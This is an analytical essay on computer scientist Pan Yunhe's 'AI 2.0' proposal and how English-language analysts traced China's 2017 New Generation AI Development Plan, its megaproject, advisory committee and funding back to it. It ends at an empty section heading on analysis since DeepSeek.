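# How Western analysts read Pan Yunhe's AI 2.0 and its influence on Chinese AI policy

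## Pan Yunhe's proposal and China's 2017 AI plan

Pan Yunhe is a Chinese computer scientist and a former executive vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), a state academy that advises the government. In 2016 he argued that artificial intelligence was entering a new stage, which he called "AI 2.0", and that China should promote it. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which set goals up to 2030. The plan shares much of Pan's vocabulary. Analysts writing in English have since tried to work out where the plan came from and whether "AI 2.0" was a real research programme or official rhetoric.

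Much of that commentary comes from a small group. DigiChina translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. It began at New America, a Washington think tank, and is now based at Stanford University. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) discussed China's latest five-year plan. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military innovation, helped DigiChina translate the AIDP and was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security when she wrote about it again in 2018. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, started the ChinAI newsletter while at Oxford to bring Chinese writing about AI to English readers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University publishes policy research and translations of Chinese documents, including the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued by China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other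 state bodies.

### Pan's career and posts

Pan was born in Hangzhou in 1946. He took a first degree in architecture at Tongji University in Shanghai and a master's in computer science at Zhejiang University, according to the Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan*. It describes him as a Chinese pioneer of computer art and "intelligent" computer-aided design, in which software helps to produce the design as well as draw it. His applications included textile patterns.

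Pan started in AI in 1978, when the computer scientist He Zhijun founded Zhejiang University's computer department and admitted him as one of its first five AI postgraduates, according to 半岛都市报's *1978年我国已有人工智能研究生* (2026), a Chinese news item based on film that the university released. In 1991 Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist behind China's missile programme, wrote Pan a three-page letter praising his work on adding thinking in images to the logic of computers. Pan ran Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006 and was executive vice president of the CAE from 2006 to 2014.

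Pan still holds several advisory posts. In June 2026 Springer published his *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the product of a CAE project called "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". According to the publisher's biography, Pan proposed and led that project, directs the national strategic advisory committee for new-generation AI, heads an AI advisory group under the Ministry of Education, and chairs two industry alliances. The larger alliance, for the AI industry, had 1,439 member organisations by February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The biography also credits Pan with a "pivotal role" in drafting the AIDP, but this is weak evidence by itself because the publisher wrote it to accompany his own book.

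### The 2016 paper

Pan made his case in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), a five-page article in *Engineering*, the CAE's journal. He opened with that year's excitement about AI, noting that large technology companies had bought about 140 AI firms since 2011 and that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. He then reviewed sixty years of AI research and identified three setbacks.

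In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a report on the state of AI. According to Pan, Lighthill thought research on automata and the central nervous system was worthwhile but disappointing, and research on robots was worthless. Pan comments that AI was still in its infancy. The next setback began in 1982, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched its "fifth-generation computer" project. The ministry wanted a machine with 1,000 processing units that could draw inferences in parallel and learn to listen and speak. By 1992 it had spent $850 million without solving the key technical problems. Pan concludes that software and new ideas should lead AI development, with hardware in support.

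His last case is Cyc, an attempt that began in 1984 to enter all human common sense into a computer by hand. (Pan places it at Stanford University, but Douglas Lenat ran it from a research consortium in Texas.) Search engines and big data overtook Cyc, and by the end of the 1990s it was in decline. Pan concludes that machines must gather knowledge from their surroundings automatically.

He traces all three failures to a mismatch between AI and its "information environment", meaning the networks, devices and data around it. He writes that this environment and the social goals that come with it always drive AI more strongly than research does. Cyc fits this diagnosis well, because the web made its hand-entered knowledge look small and slow to collect. The other two cases fit less well, because Pan's remarks on them concern the youth of the field and a mistaken emphasis on hardware, and he does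 not show that a different information environment would have prevented either failure.

If the environment drives the field, a large enough change in the environment should produce a new stage. Pan names four changes:

- Phones, sensors, wearable devices and connected vehicles have spread through cities. The world used to consist of two spaces, the physical world and human society, and cyberspace has now joined them as a third.
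- Demand has moved outside the university. Hospitals, factories, transport systems and city governments want AI, and companies now push the research that academic curiosity once drove.
- The goals have changed. Researchers used to aim at simulating human intelligence on a computer. They now also aim at systems that combine people and machines, at crowds organised over networks, and at very complex systems such as whole cities.
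- The data have changed. AI now depends on big data, sensor readings and mixtures of text, image and sound, which Pan thinks will challenge the Turing test, an older standard for machine intelligence that works through symbols alone.

From this, Pan derives what he calls a preliminary definition of AI 2.0. It is "the new generation of AI", based on the new information environment and serving new development goals, such as intelligent cities, digital economies, smart vehicles and better medicine. The definition doesn't include any particular algorithm. Pan does expect some technical features, chiefly machine learning that combines data with existing knowledge and is easier to explain and more general than the deep learning of 2016. But a system counts as AI 2.0 mostly because of the data it draws on and the need it meets.

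### The five research directions

Big-data intelligence means turning large amounts of data into knowledge that a machine can act on. Pan's main example is AlphaGo, which learned from human games and games against itself until it could judge both the next move and the chance of winning from a given position. He also mentions DeepMind software that controlled 120 variables in a Google data centre, including fans and windows, and improved its power efficiency by 15%. The saving he reports, "hundreds of billions of dollars", cannot be right, because Google's parent company took in about 90 billion dollars in 2016. Pan wanted similar software for China's data centres, which by his estimate used as much energy as the Three Gorges power station produced.

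Internet crowd intelligence is problem-solving by many people and machines linked by a network. Pan was thinking largely of people, though DigiChina's translators call it "swarm intelligence", which can suggest drones. His examples include Wikipedia and EyeWire, an online game from Princeton University in which 165,000 volunteers in 145 countries coloured in nerve cells from mammalian retinas. Their work helped scientists trace how the cells connect and how the retina detects motion. At the simplest level, an organiser shares out small tasks, and at the most difficult, the crowd forms what Pan calls a problem-solving ecosystem. He considered the theory of such systems still preliminary.

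Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video in one process of perception and reasoning. Pan gives the example of programs that generate written descriptions of videos, which requires connecting images with the meanings of words. He credits "Chinese scientists" with the concept of cross-media computing, citing a 2008 paper he co-wrote, so at least this direction grew out of his own research.

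Hybrid-augmented intelligence combines people and machines so that together they do more than either could alone, which Pan writes as "1 + 1 > 2". His examples include an exoskeleton and surgery that a doctor and a machine perform together. He also thought machines could surpass human intelligence in specialised fields, and judged that AI already equalled or exceeded people in some, such as recognition and translation. But he thought machines surpassing people in general intelligence was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". That judgement supports his case for hybrid systems, because if machines will not match people in general intelligence for decades, it makes sense to build systems that use both. It is also hard to reconcile with later readings of the AIDP as a route to general AI.

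Pan has since spoken about general-purpose models, a narrower subject than general intelligence. In September 2025, gmt8press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025), a short news digest, reported his view that it might be more natural to train specialised large models first and then combine them into general ones, much as people become specialists before they become generalists.

Autonomous intelligent systems are machines that act on their own, such as driverless vehicles, drones and factory equipment. Pan contrasts them with robots that copy the bodies of people or animals, most of which, he says, failed in use. The US military tried a four-legged "mechanical mule" and then went back to developing unmanned combat vehicles. Making existing machines intelligent was easier and cheaper than building artificial animals, and Pan thought this was particularly important for Chinese manufacturers to understand.

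Pan based his case for a national effort on Chinese demand. More than 330 Chinese cities were building "intelligent city" systems, a market of over 80 billion yuan, and industrial robot sales had risen 54% to 56,000 in 2014. He urged China to plan and carry out a strategy as soon as possible, and suggested that scientists and think tanks cooperate across borders on AI 2.0. The article sets out a research agenda and appeals to policymakers, but it includes no budget, timetable or lead agency, so those parts of a state plan had to come from elsewhere.

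### The AIDP

The State Council completed the AIDP on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. By 1 August, four analysts had translated the whole text into English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan has three stages, each with targets for the size of the AI industry.

| By | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI technology and its uses | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
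| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

By the government's own figures, the core industry has grown well ahead of this schedule. China's industry minister put its size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target, but neither text defines the core industry, so the figures may not be comparable. Official histories still include the AIDP. 千龙网's *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026), an account on a Beijing news portal, places it in a series of national plans from the 2016 five-year plan to the "AI+" drive proposed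 in 2025.

The plan's research agenda is the part closest to Pan's paper. The State Council listed eight basic theories for Chinese scientists to develop, five of which correspond to his five directions. The other three are advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI. The drafters acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and that it trailed in high-end chips. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, drew attention to this candour.

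The industrial aims cover robots, vehicles and virtual reality, as well as the use of AI in manufacturing, farming, logistics and finance. Companies are to choose the technical approaches and lead in setting product standards, while the state plans, funds and regulates.

The plan calls for regulating AI through rules on legal liability and privacy, a code of ethics for developers, and a system for testing and supervising algorithms. It also calls for using AI to govern, in courts, city management, policing and the early detection of threats to social stability. Its defence aims come under "military-civilian integration", a policy of sharing technology and facilities between the armed forces and civilian institutions. Military uses in the plan include command decisions and defence equipment.

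A leading group for science and technology reform coordinates all this, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) houses the office that carries it out. The State Council also called for an AI strategy advisory committee, which Pan now directs.

The research effort centres on a "megaproject", a large research programme on the Chinese state's short list of priority technologies. A place on the list brings central funding and other policy support. According to Kania's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018), the government launched 15 megaprojects in August 2016, to run until 2030. They covered big data, intelligent manufacturing and robotics, but none was dedicated to AI. In May 2017, two months before the AIDP appeared, MOST announced a sixteenth, called "AI 2.0".

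The AIDP then built its research programme around that addition, in a scheme it called "1 + N". The "1" is the AI megaproject, which covers basic theory and technologies that many applications share. The "N" is the other state programmes that are meant to support or use AI, including those for chips, brain science, quantum computing and robotics.

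## How analysts traced the plan back to AI 2.0

The AI megaproject at the centre of the "1 + N" scheme is the clearest link between AI 2.0 and the AIDP. The full chain runs from Pan's paper and a CAE proposal, through the megaproject, to the AIDP and then to the committee that advises on carrying it out. Analysts writing in English each supplied part of this chain. Jeffrey Ding identified the CAE's proposal, Elsa Kania reported the science ministry's announcement, and Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich described the committee. Readers can see the connection to Pan's own paper only by comparing the documents.

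### From the academy's proposal to a megaproject

Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, listed AI 2.0 among China's recent AI plans. He described it as a CAE proposal that joined the 15 existing megaprojects in February 2017 and did not mention Pan. His source was a Chinese press article of 21 February 2017, whose headline announced the start of the AI 2.0 era. The Chinese headline includes the academy's journal (院刊), which Ding's English version shortens to the academy. The full phrase seems to refer to the articles that Pan and his colleagues had just published in the academy's journals.

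Kania's date in The Diplomat, May 2017, is three months later. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report on the Chinese military and AI, had said only that the ministry "later announced" the decision. Both dates may be right, if the press reported the decision in February and the ministry formally announced it in May. Neither analyst cites the decision itself, so this is only the most likely reading. Ding dates the first 15 megaprojects to July 2016 and Kania dates them to August. This may be because State Council documents can have one date for completion and a later one for release, as the AIDP did.

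An earlier news report matters more for Pan's role, because it came out before his paper. In July 2017, shortly before the AIDP came out, Kania described the coming national plan in China Brief's *Swarms at War*. She noted that it was also called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", and cited a report of 18 November, which must mean 2016, by Xinhua, the state news agency. Pan's journal accepted his paper on 23 December 2016 and released it on 28 December, almost six weeks after the Xinhua report.

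The plan can't have originated with the published paper, because the state already had an AI 2.0 initiative while the paper was still awaiting publication. But Pan led the academy's research project on AI 2.0, so he may well have shaped the proposal before he published the argument for it.

The name "AI 2.0" did not last. A draft guide for research teams applying for funding in 2018, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, calls the megaproject "New Generation Artificial Intelligence", so anyone who searches later documents for "AI 2.0" will miss it. The megaproject was to run for three years in three parts: basic theory, core technologies, and chips and systems. The basic-theory part had seven research directions, with one or two projects in each. The first direction was new neural network models, and the third was cross-media causal inference, which recalls one of Pan's directions.

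The word "megaproject" may also confuse English-language readers, because it does not always refer to AI 2.0 in English accounts of Chinese AI. In October 2017, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, issued requirements for what Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, translate as an "AI Innovation and Development Megaproject". This project covered facial recognition and AI chips, among other things.

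### Comparing the texts

The phrase "AI 2.0" (人工智能2.0) does not appear in the State Council's Chinese text, which uses "new generation AI" (新一代人工智能) throughout. The two labels are close in meaning, since Pan had defined AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI", but an analyst who applies "AI 2.0" to the AIDP took the term from another source.

In August 2017, Kania wrote in her part of the brief by Creemers and colleagues that the plan called for progress in new "AI 2.0" technologies, and she listed those technologies. Her quotation marks could lead a reader to think the term came from the plan. The table shows her list beside Pan's directions and the AIDP's eight basic theories, in the wording of DigiChina's translation.

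| Pan's research directions | The AIDP's basic theories | Kania's list |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Big data intelligence | Big data intelligence |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Swarm intelligence | Swarm intelligence (listed twice) |
| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-media sensing and computing | Cross-media intelligence |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Hybrid and enhanced intelligence | Hybrid-augmented intelligence |
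| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Autonomous coordination and control, and optimised decision-making | Autonomous intelligent systems |
| No separate direction | High-level machine learning | Named separately |
| No separate direction | Brain-inspired intelligence computing | Named separately |
| No separate direction | Quantum intelligent computing | Named separately |

All five of Pan's directions reappear in both lists. Kania named the remaining theories in a separate sentence, as approaches that could change the paradigm of AI. This closely follows the plan, whose drafters divided the eight theories in the same place. They described the five that match Pan's directions as theories with clear applied goals that could upgrade existing technology, and the other three, machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, as research that might change the field's paradigm.

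The passage on the megaproject, the "1" in "1 + N", gives stronger evidence. The drafters named five theories for the project to study, and they are the five that match Pan's. The list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "etc.", so it does not exclude other work. Brain science and quantum computing appear a few lines later, under the "N", because they already had their own megaprojects. The project that Ding and Kania knew as AI 2.0 therefore kept Pan's outline after the drafters dropped that name from the plan, and at least two of the additions look like neighbouring programmes that the drafters wanted to connect to it.

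Advanced machine learning is less of an addition than it appears in the table. Pan had expected AI 2.0 to include explainable and more general machine learning, and the AIDP's aim for advanced machine learning theory is highly interpretable AI that generalises well.

Some of the matches are whole phrases. In early 2017 the journal *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* published a group of articles on AI 2.0. *Challenges and opportunities*, which Pan co-wrote with Zhuang, Wu and Chen, describes learning that "combines data-driven and knowledge-guided" methods (数据驱动与知识引导相结合). The same twelve characters appear in the AIDP's entry on big data intelligence. The match is not visible in DigiChina's English translation, which has "data-driven and knowledge-driven AI methods" at that point.

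Another match is with an article on hybrid-augmented intelligence by other researchers, Zheng Nanning and colleagues (2017). It listed the basic elements of such intelligence as intuitive reasoning and causal models, and memory and knowledge evolution. The AIDP's passage on hybrid intelligence contains the same series, with one word for "and" changed. The match is too specific to be explained by general vocabulary, but it does not show who copied whom. The plan's drafters may have used the articles, or both may have drawn on an unpublished CAE document. Either way, the wording points to a group of researchers as much as to Pan.

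### Crowds and swarms

Pan's "crowd intelligence" and DigiChina's "swarm intelligence" both translate the Chinese term 群体智能, which the State Council also used. Another of the early 2017 articles, *AI 2.0时代的群体智能*, has the English title "Crowd intelligence in AI 2.0 era". Its Chinese keywords include the term along with those for crowdsourcing and human-based computation.

DigiChina's four translators rendered the term as "swarm" in most places, but also as "mass", "collective" and "group", and they once translated its shortened form as "crowd". A reader of the English text cannot tell that "mass intelligence incentive algorithms" and "group intelligent service platforms" belong to the same research direction.

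In the Chinese plan, crowd intelligence is mainly about people working together online. The drafters asked for a theory of crowd intelligence "based on the internet" (基于互联网). The technologies they listed include large-scale collaboration and the open sharing of knowledge, in a system that could support tens of millions of participants across the country. They proposed platforms for software development, collective innovation and the sharing economy. They listed drones separately, under autonomous systems.

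The word "swarm" suggests drones, especially to readers interested in the military. In a China Brief article, Kania describes how a state electronics company flew 67 drones in formation in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017, and considers how the Chinese military might use such swarms against American aircraft carriers. Kania also lists swarm intelligence among the focus areas of AI 2.0, and explains in a note that Chinese sources seemed to use 群体智能 and 集群智能 more or less interchangeably.

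She had some grounds for this. Computer scientists also use 群体智能 for algorithms modelled on ants and birds, and the AIDP includes an item on coordinated decision-making and control for mobile groups, which could apply to robots. A laboratory at China's National University of Defense Technology also contributed to the 2017 article on crowd intelligence. But a reader who goes from the drone article to the English translation could easily mistake a programme about online collaboration for a weapons programme. The word "swarm" also makes it harder to see that the plan drew on AI 2.0, because one of Pan's five directions then seems to have no counterpart in the plan.

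### The advisory committee

MOST announced the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee in November 2017, four months after the plan. Triolo and Goodrich named Pan as its head and listed 27 members, including him. Five come from companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics. At least three have links to the military or the defence industry. The list also includes an immunologist, a city planner and a specialist in intelligent agriculture.

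Triolo and Goodrich thought the committee "heavy on academicians", and their table gives 15 members as academicians of the CAE. That figure is too high, since some of them, such as Mei Hong and Xu Zongben, belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a different body. But the list does connect the committee with AI 2.0 in a way that its compilers did not point out. The first seven names are Pan Yunhe, Chen Chun, Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Wu Cheng and Li Bohu. All seven had written for *Frontiers* in January or February 2017, and their articles covered all five of Pan's directions:

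- Pan and Chen Chun wrote on big data.
- Li Wei wrote on crowd intelligence.
- Gao Wen wrote on cross-media analysis.
- Zheng Nanning wrote on hybrid intelligence.
- Wu Cheng wrote on autonomous systems.

Li Bohu wrote on manufacturing, one of the main uses Pan had in mind. The people who had explained AI 2.0 to other researchers before the plan were now advising the state on carrying it out.

This continuity makes it more likely that the group contributed to the plan, but a later appointment can't establish who drafted an earlier text. MOST may have chosen these scientists because they had helped write the AIDP, or just as easily because they were senior and already agreed with its research agenda. In July 2018, the Ministry of Education also appointed Pan to its own AI advisory group (Ministry of Education, 2018).

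The publisher's biography credits Pan with a "pivotal role" in the plan. Wu Fei, Pan and their co-authors also say in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, a 2020 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that they took part in the plan's stages. They were in a position to know, but taking part can mean anything from drafting a chapter to commenting on one, and they had an interest in being associated with a prominent national policy.

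None of the English-language analysts discussed here credits Pan by name with the plan's language. Triolo and Goodrich mention him, but as a specialist in advanced manufacturing and a deputy chairman of the China Association for Artificial Intelligence, and they do not connect him with AI 2.0. Ding and Kania mention AI 2.0 but not Pan. The case for his influence therefore rests on the documents and on what the participants say about themselves.

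### Other explanations of the plan's origin

Most analysts were asking why China's government decided to make AI a national priority in 2017, rather than whether the plan came from AI 2.0. Several of their answers are compatible with a CAE research agenda.

AlphaGo's victory is the most popular explanation for the plan. Ding, drawing on a *New York Times* report, wrote that two professors who had consulted on the AIDP called the victory a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. He added that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2016 peaked just after the match, and that military researchers held a workshop on its lessons for command. The professors' testimony is the better evidence, since search figures measure the public's interest rather than the government's. It also confirms that academics contributed to the plan, though Ding does not name them. AlphaGo's victory can explain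 the timing, but it does little to explain why the plan includes crowd intelligence or cross-media computing.

Another explanation is that American reports influenced the plan. The Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016. Ding cites Gregory Allen and Kania, who saw similarities between these reports and the AIDP and suggested that China's drafters knew the reports well. He treats American influence as a reasonable hypothesis, but warns in a footnote against "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that other governments react to events as one's own would. The dates allow for some influence on the AIDP, but they make it unlikely that the reports shaped the basic idea of AI 2.0, which Xinhua was reporting by mid-November.

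Ding himself put more weight on earlier Chinese policy. He argued that China's AI planning began before the AIDP, and pointed to "Internet Plus", a 2015 initiative to bring the internet into traditional industries. In May 2016 the initiative produced a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. The AIDP mentions that plan as part of the foundation it builds on. The 2016 plan is a more plausible model than Pan's paper for the industrial side of the AIDP, including the targets that Pan never proposed.

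In 2006 the State Council issued a science and technology plan to run until 2020, with 16 megaprojects and an estimated 500 billion yuan for research. Ding wrote that the designation of AI 2.0 as a megaproject followed that plan's framework. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft the 2006 plan. If even a fraction of that number worked on the AIDP, it had no single author, and anyone could show at most that Pan supplied part of it.

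In a brief written with colleagues, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre explained the AIDP through the logic of central planning. Party leaders identify the main tension in Chinese society, which at that time was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity, and officials derive a series of smaller problems from it. On this view, AI is one more technology for solving those problems. Creemers also observed that some phrases were in the plan to "soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needed consensus. Any argument from shared vocabulary therefore needs caution, because a phrase may be there to satisfy the institution that wanted it. This explanation fits the five directions less well, since they structure the research programme and recur in the megaproject's list of tasks.

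Triolo and Graham Webster wrote in the same brief that the plan was "clearly driven by" MOST, a ministry losing influence that had tied AI to almost every other science programme and gained a new office to run the work. Ding also found a sign of rivalry, since the 2016 Internet Plus plan had given four agencies responsibility for AI, but the AIDP placed its implementation office under MOST alone. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, instead told reporters that the plan rested on "our judgement and vision", according to China Daily (2017). MOST's interest in the plan is compatible with the academy's authorship of its research agenda, because a ministry that wanted to lead on AI needed a programme, and the academy's was available by November 2016.

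## Whether analysts saw a research programme or a slogan

Creemers and colleagues opened their August 2017 brief for DigiChina by asking where the hype about Chinese AI ended and the real agenda for "AI 2.0" began. They found the AIDP vague and grandiose in places, which they thought was typical of such documents, but believed it contained real signals. They then gave three different answers in separately written parts.

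Creemers was the most doubtful. The Moon landing had one clear goal, he wrote, whereas the AIDP's drafters had produced something like a child's list for Santa Claus, with little idea of how to get the items except by spending money. He had seen the same problem in "informatization", China's long effort to bring computers and the internet into government. That effort had several aims, some conflicting, and its results were mixed. He still took the plan seriously. Chinese officials had spent political capital on it, and he expected considerable resources to follow.

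Triolo and Webster saw a science ministry trying to stay relevant. They doubted that the state would lead Chinese AI, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best researchers. The analysts expected China to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, but suspected this would happen with or without a government plan. They were more impressed by the drafters' attention to law and ethics, which they thought unusually far-sighted.

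Kania took the research agenda most seriously. She argued that the plan was more than rhetoric because its drafters had set out a detailed agenda with significant funding. She also pointed to supporting measures such as shared open-source platforms, new AI degree courses and the recruitment of scientists from abroad. She thought China might overtake the United States, but said the outcome of the research agenda remained to be seen. The published plan shows the detail she described, but the funding was harder to check, and she gave no figure for it.

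DigiChina's editors returned to these answers in October 2019, in their introduction to the special report *AI Policy and China*. They credited Chinese officials, businesspeople and researchers with remarkable efforts since 2017, but suggested that the plan's targets had been "educated guesses".

The three answers conflict less than they seem to, because the analysts judged different things. Creemers assessed the whole plan, Triolo and Webster asked who would lead the industry, and Kania looked mainly at the research. A plan can be a bureaucratic compromise and still contain a serious research programme. It helps to ask separately whether AI 2.0 guided research, redirected funding, or changed what companies built.

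### Research

Laskai, who wrote *Beijing’s AI Strategy* for the US Council on Foreign Relations in August 2017, thought MOST was taking over from scientists in deciding what the state's researchers would work on. He wrote that scientists from the CAE and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already begun several AI megaprojects, including "China AI 2.0", which some people compared to the Apollo programme. In his account, MOST's officials were now using the AIDP, and the new office that would carry it out, to reassert themselves over the two academies and other ministries. He feared that this would add bureaucracy and competing aims, and wrote that senior MOST officials had a history of intervening in research funding for short-term political reasons.

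If Laskai was right, the CAE had been steering AI research before the plan came out and stood to lose from it. That would strengthen the academy's claim to have originated AI 2.0, but also make the AIDP something of a defeat for the academy. Laskai does not identify any particular decision that MOST took over, and later events only partly fit his account. MOST got its office, but the megaproject kept Pan's five directions, and MOST chose Pan to head the advisory committee. The academy seems to have lost administrative control but kept much of its influence over the content. It also still publishes its own view of where the field is going. In July 2025 it released a list of nearly 300 technologies it expected to become important within five to ten years, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025).

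The best evidence on whether AI 2.0 guided research is the work that MOST offered to fund. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) analyses the 16 research tasks in the megaproject's 2018 call for proposals. Colvin and his colleagues work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. To compare Chinese and American spending, they checked each task against the definition of AI that the US government uses for its own research budget. The table uses the tasks' titles to group them under Pan's directions.

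| Pan's direction | Tasks in the 2018 call | AI by the US definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | None by name; the closest is an engine for learning domain knowledge that generalises | Yes |
| Crowd intelligence | How crowd intelligence emerges; how to stimulate and pool it | Yes |
| Cross-media intelligence | Causal inference; analysis and reasoning | Yes |
| Hybrid-augmented intelligence | Systems with a person in the loop; hardware and software for human-machine cooperation | No |
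| Autonomous intelligent systems | Sensing and manipulation by unmanned systems; learning of precise movements by autonomous agents | No |
| No clear match | New neural networks; adaptive perception; active perception of scenes; decisions with incomplete information; coordinated control in manufacturing; sensing chips; neural-network chips | Five of the seven |

Eight of the 16 tasks clearly belong to four of Pan's five directions, and a ninth is close to the fifth. The tasks formed a research programme in the ordinary sense. MOST described them, invited proposals and awarded funding. Universities or government institutes led all but two of the funded projects.

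As the right-hand column shows, all four tasks on hybrid and autonomous systems fall outside the US definition of AI, because American officials count such work as human-computer interaction or robotics. Two of Pan's five directions would therefore not count as AI in an American budget.

It is harder to say whether the megaproject changed what scientists did. A researcher who already worked on cross-media computing, as Pan did, could apply under the new heading without changing their research.

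### Money

Ding reported two criticisms of megaprojects in a note to his table of Chinese AI plans. US-based scientists involved with the Chinese Academy of Sciences had complained that megaprojects diverted resources from work that researchers proposed themselves. A more cynical view was that megaprojects repackaged programmes that MOST and other agencies already ran. Ding's sources for these criticisms date from 2006 and 2011, so they concern an earlier generation of megaprojects. In 2004, as officials shifted the draft of the 2006 science plan towards megaprojects, a group of prominent Chinese scientists attacked it in a special issue of *Nature*. Despite these criticisms, Ding expected the AI megaproject to bring significant grants.

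Funding was slow to appear. In February 2018, nine months after the announcement that Kania reported, Triolo and Goodrich still wrote about a dedicated AI megaproject as something China might establish. They may have missed the announcement or discounted it because no funding had followed.

The 2018 call had a budget of 870 million yuan, or about $131 million. Colvin and colleagues assumed this would cover the full length of the projects, but they could not find out how much MOST paid each one. The teams also had to raise matching funds, but the award notices did not list the amounts.

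For comparison with that figure, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a paper for CSET, that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, or closer to ten billion at most. They worked out what share of two well-documented civilian programmes went to AI, then applied those shares to the finance ministry's totals for research. Their military estimate was much rougher, because China does not publish a budget for defence research. They asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude.

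Even so, Acharya and Arnold could rule out the claim that China was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on public AI research. They thought Chinese public spending was of the same order as American spending. A US Air Force general had said in 2018 that Chinese spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators often repeated the number as if it referred to public research.

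By this measure the megaproject was small. Its whole 2018 budget, spread over several years, was less than a tenth of the low end of their range for a single year. The 2018 call concentrated on theory and early-stage technology, so the megaproject may have mattered more to basic research, which they thought received only a small part of the total.

Acharya and Arnold left megaprojects out of their calculation of AI's share because the public data were too limited. They also covered only one year, so their estimate can't show whether spending rose after the AIDP.

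Colvin and colleagues did find some support for the suspicion of repackaging. They searched China's other national research programmes for words related to AI and found 61 projects in the 2018 round, but judged only 11 to be mainly about AI. Another 33 belonged to neighbouring fields such as robotics and data management, and many of the projects had little or nothing to do with AI despite their descriptions. Researchers and officials would have had good reason to mention AI once the State Council had made it a priority. But the search terms were deliberately broad, and these projects were outside the megaproject, so the finding is stronger evidence about the general fashion for AI than about AI 2.0.

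### Companies

Triolo and Goodrich argued that the Chinese state was "riding a wave" of private investment. In November 2017 MOST named four companies to a national AI team and gave each a field: smart cities for Alibaba, self-driving vehicles for Baidu, medical imaging for Tencent and speech recognition for iFlytek. All four were already working in those fields, and Triolo and Goodrich thought officials were keen to take the credit.

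They also thought it very likely that companies together spent more on AI research than the government did, although the government published no total that could confirm this. They gave the example of Baidu, which had announced an extra $1.5 billion over three years for its self-driving programme, more than eleven times the budget of the megaproject's 2018 call.

Ding also argued against treating the AIDP as the start of Chinese AI policy, and the argument applies equally to AI 2.0. Local governments and companies were already making their own plans before the AIDP appeared. A month earlier, for example, Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund. In 2016 the State Council had placed AI sixth among 69 tasks for developing strategic industries. The Wilson Center (2017), a Washington research institute, traced significant policy support back to the 2006 science plan, which gave priority to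 smart sensors, robots and virtual reality.

China's AI investment boom began before the AIDP, though the plan may have kept it going. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2025) report that Chinese start-ups received 11% of the world's equity funding for AI companies in 2016 and 48% in 2017. They describe the AIDP as a catalyst that directed existing government venture funds towards AI. But the State Council released the plan only in July 2017, and Triolo and Goodrich had noticed deals picking up early that year.

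In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan makes the best case for the plan's effect on business, having followed events closely at the time and talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students. He describes Chinese technology plans as a call and response, in which the leadership signals that a technology matters and officials and investors across the country compete to act on it. After the AIDP, one branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan thinks much of this spending was wasteful, but that the plan still had a real effect, with a surge of start-ups and a major expansion of academic research. He concedes that nobody can fully separate the effect of policy from existing momentum.

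AI 2.0 plays no part in this explanation, because the police in Beijing did not need a theory of hybrid intelligence to see that their superiors wanted more AI. Neither Sheehan nor Triolo and Goodrich name a product that a company built because of Pan's research agenda, and the evidence they give suggests that it had little influence on companies.

### AI 2.0 in analysis since DeepSeek

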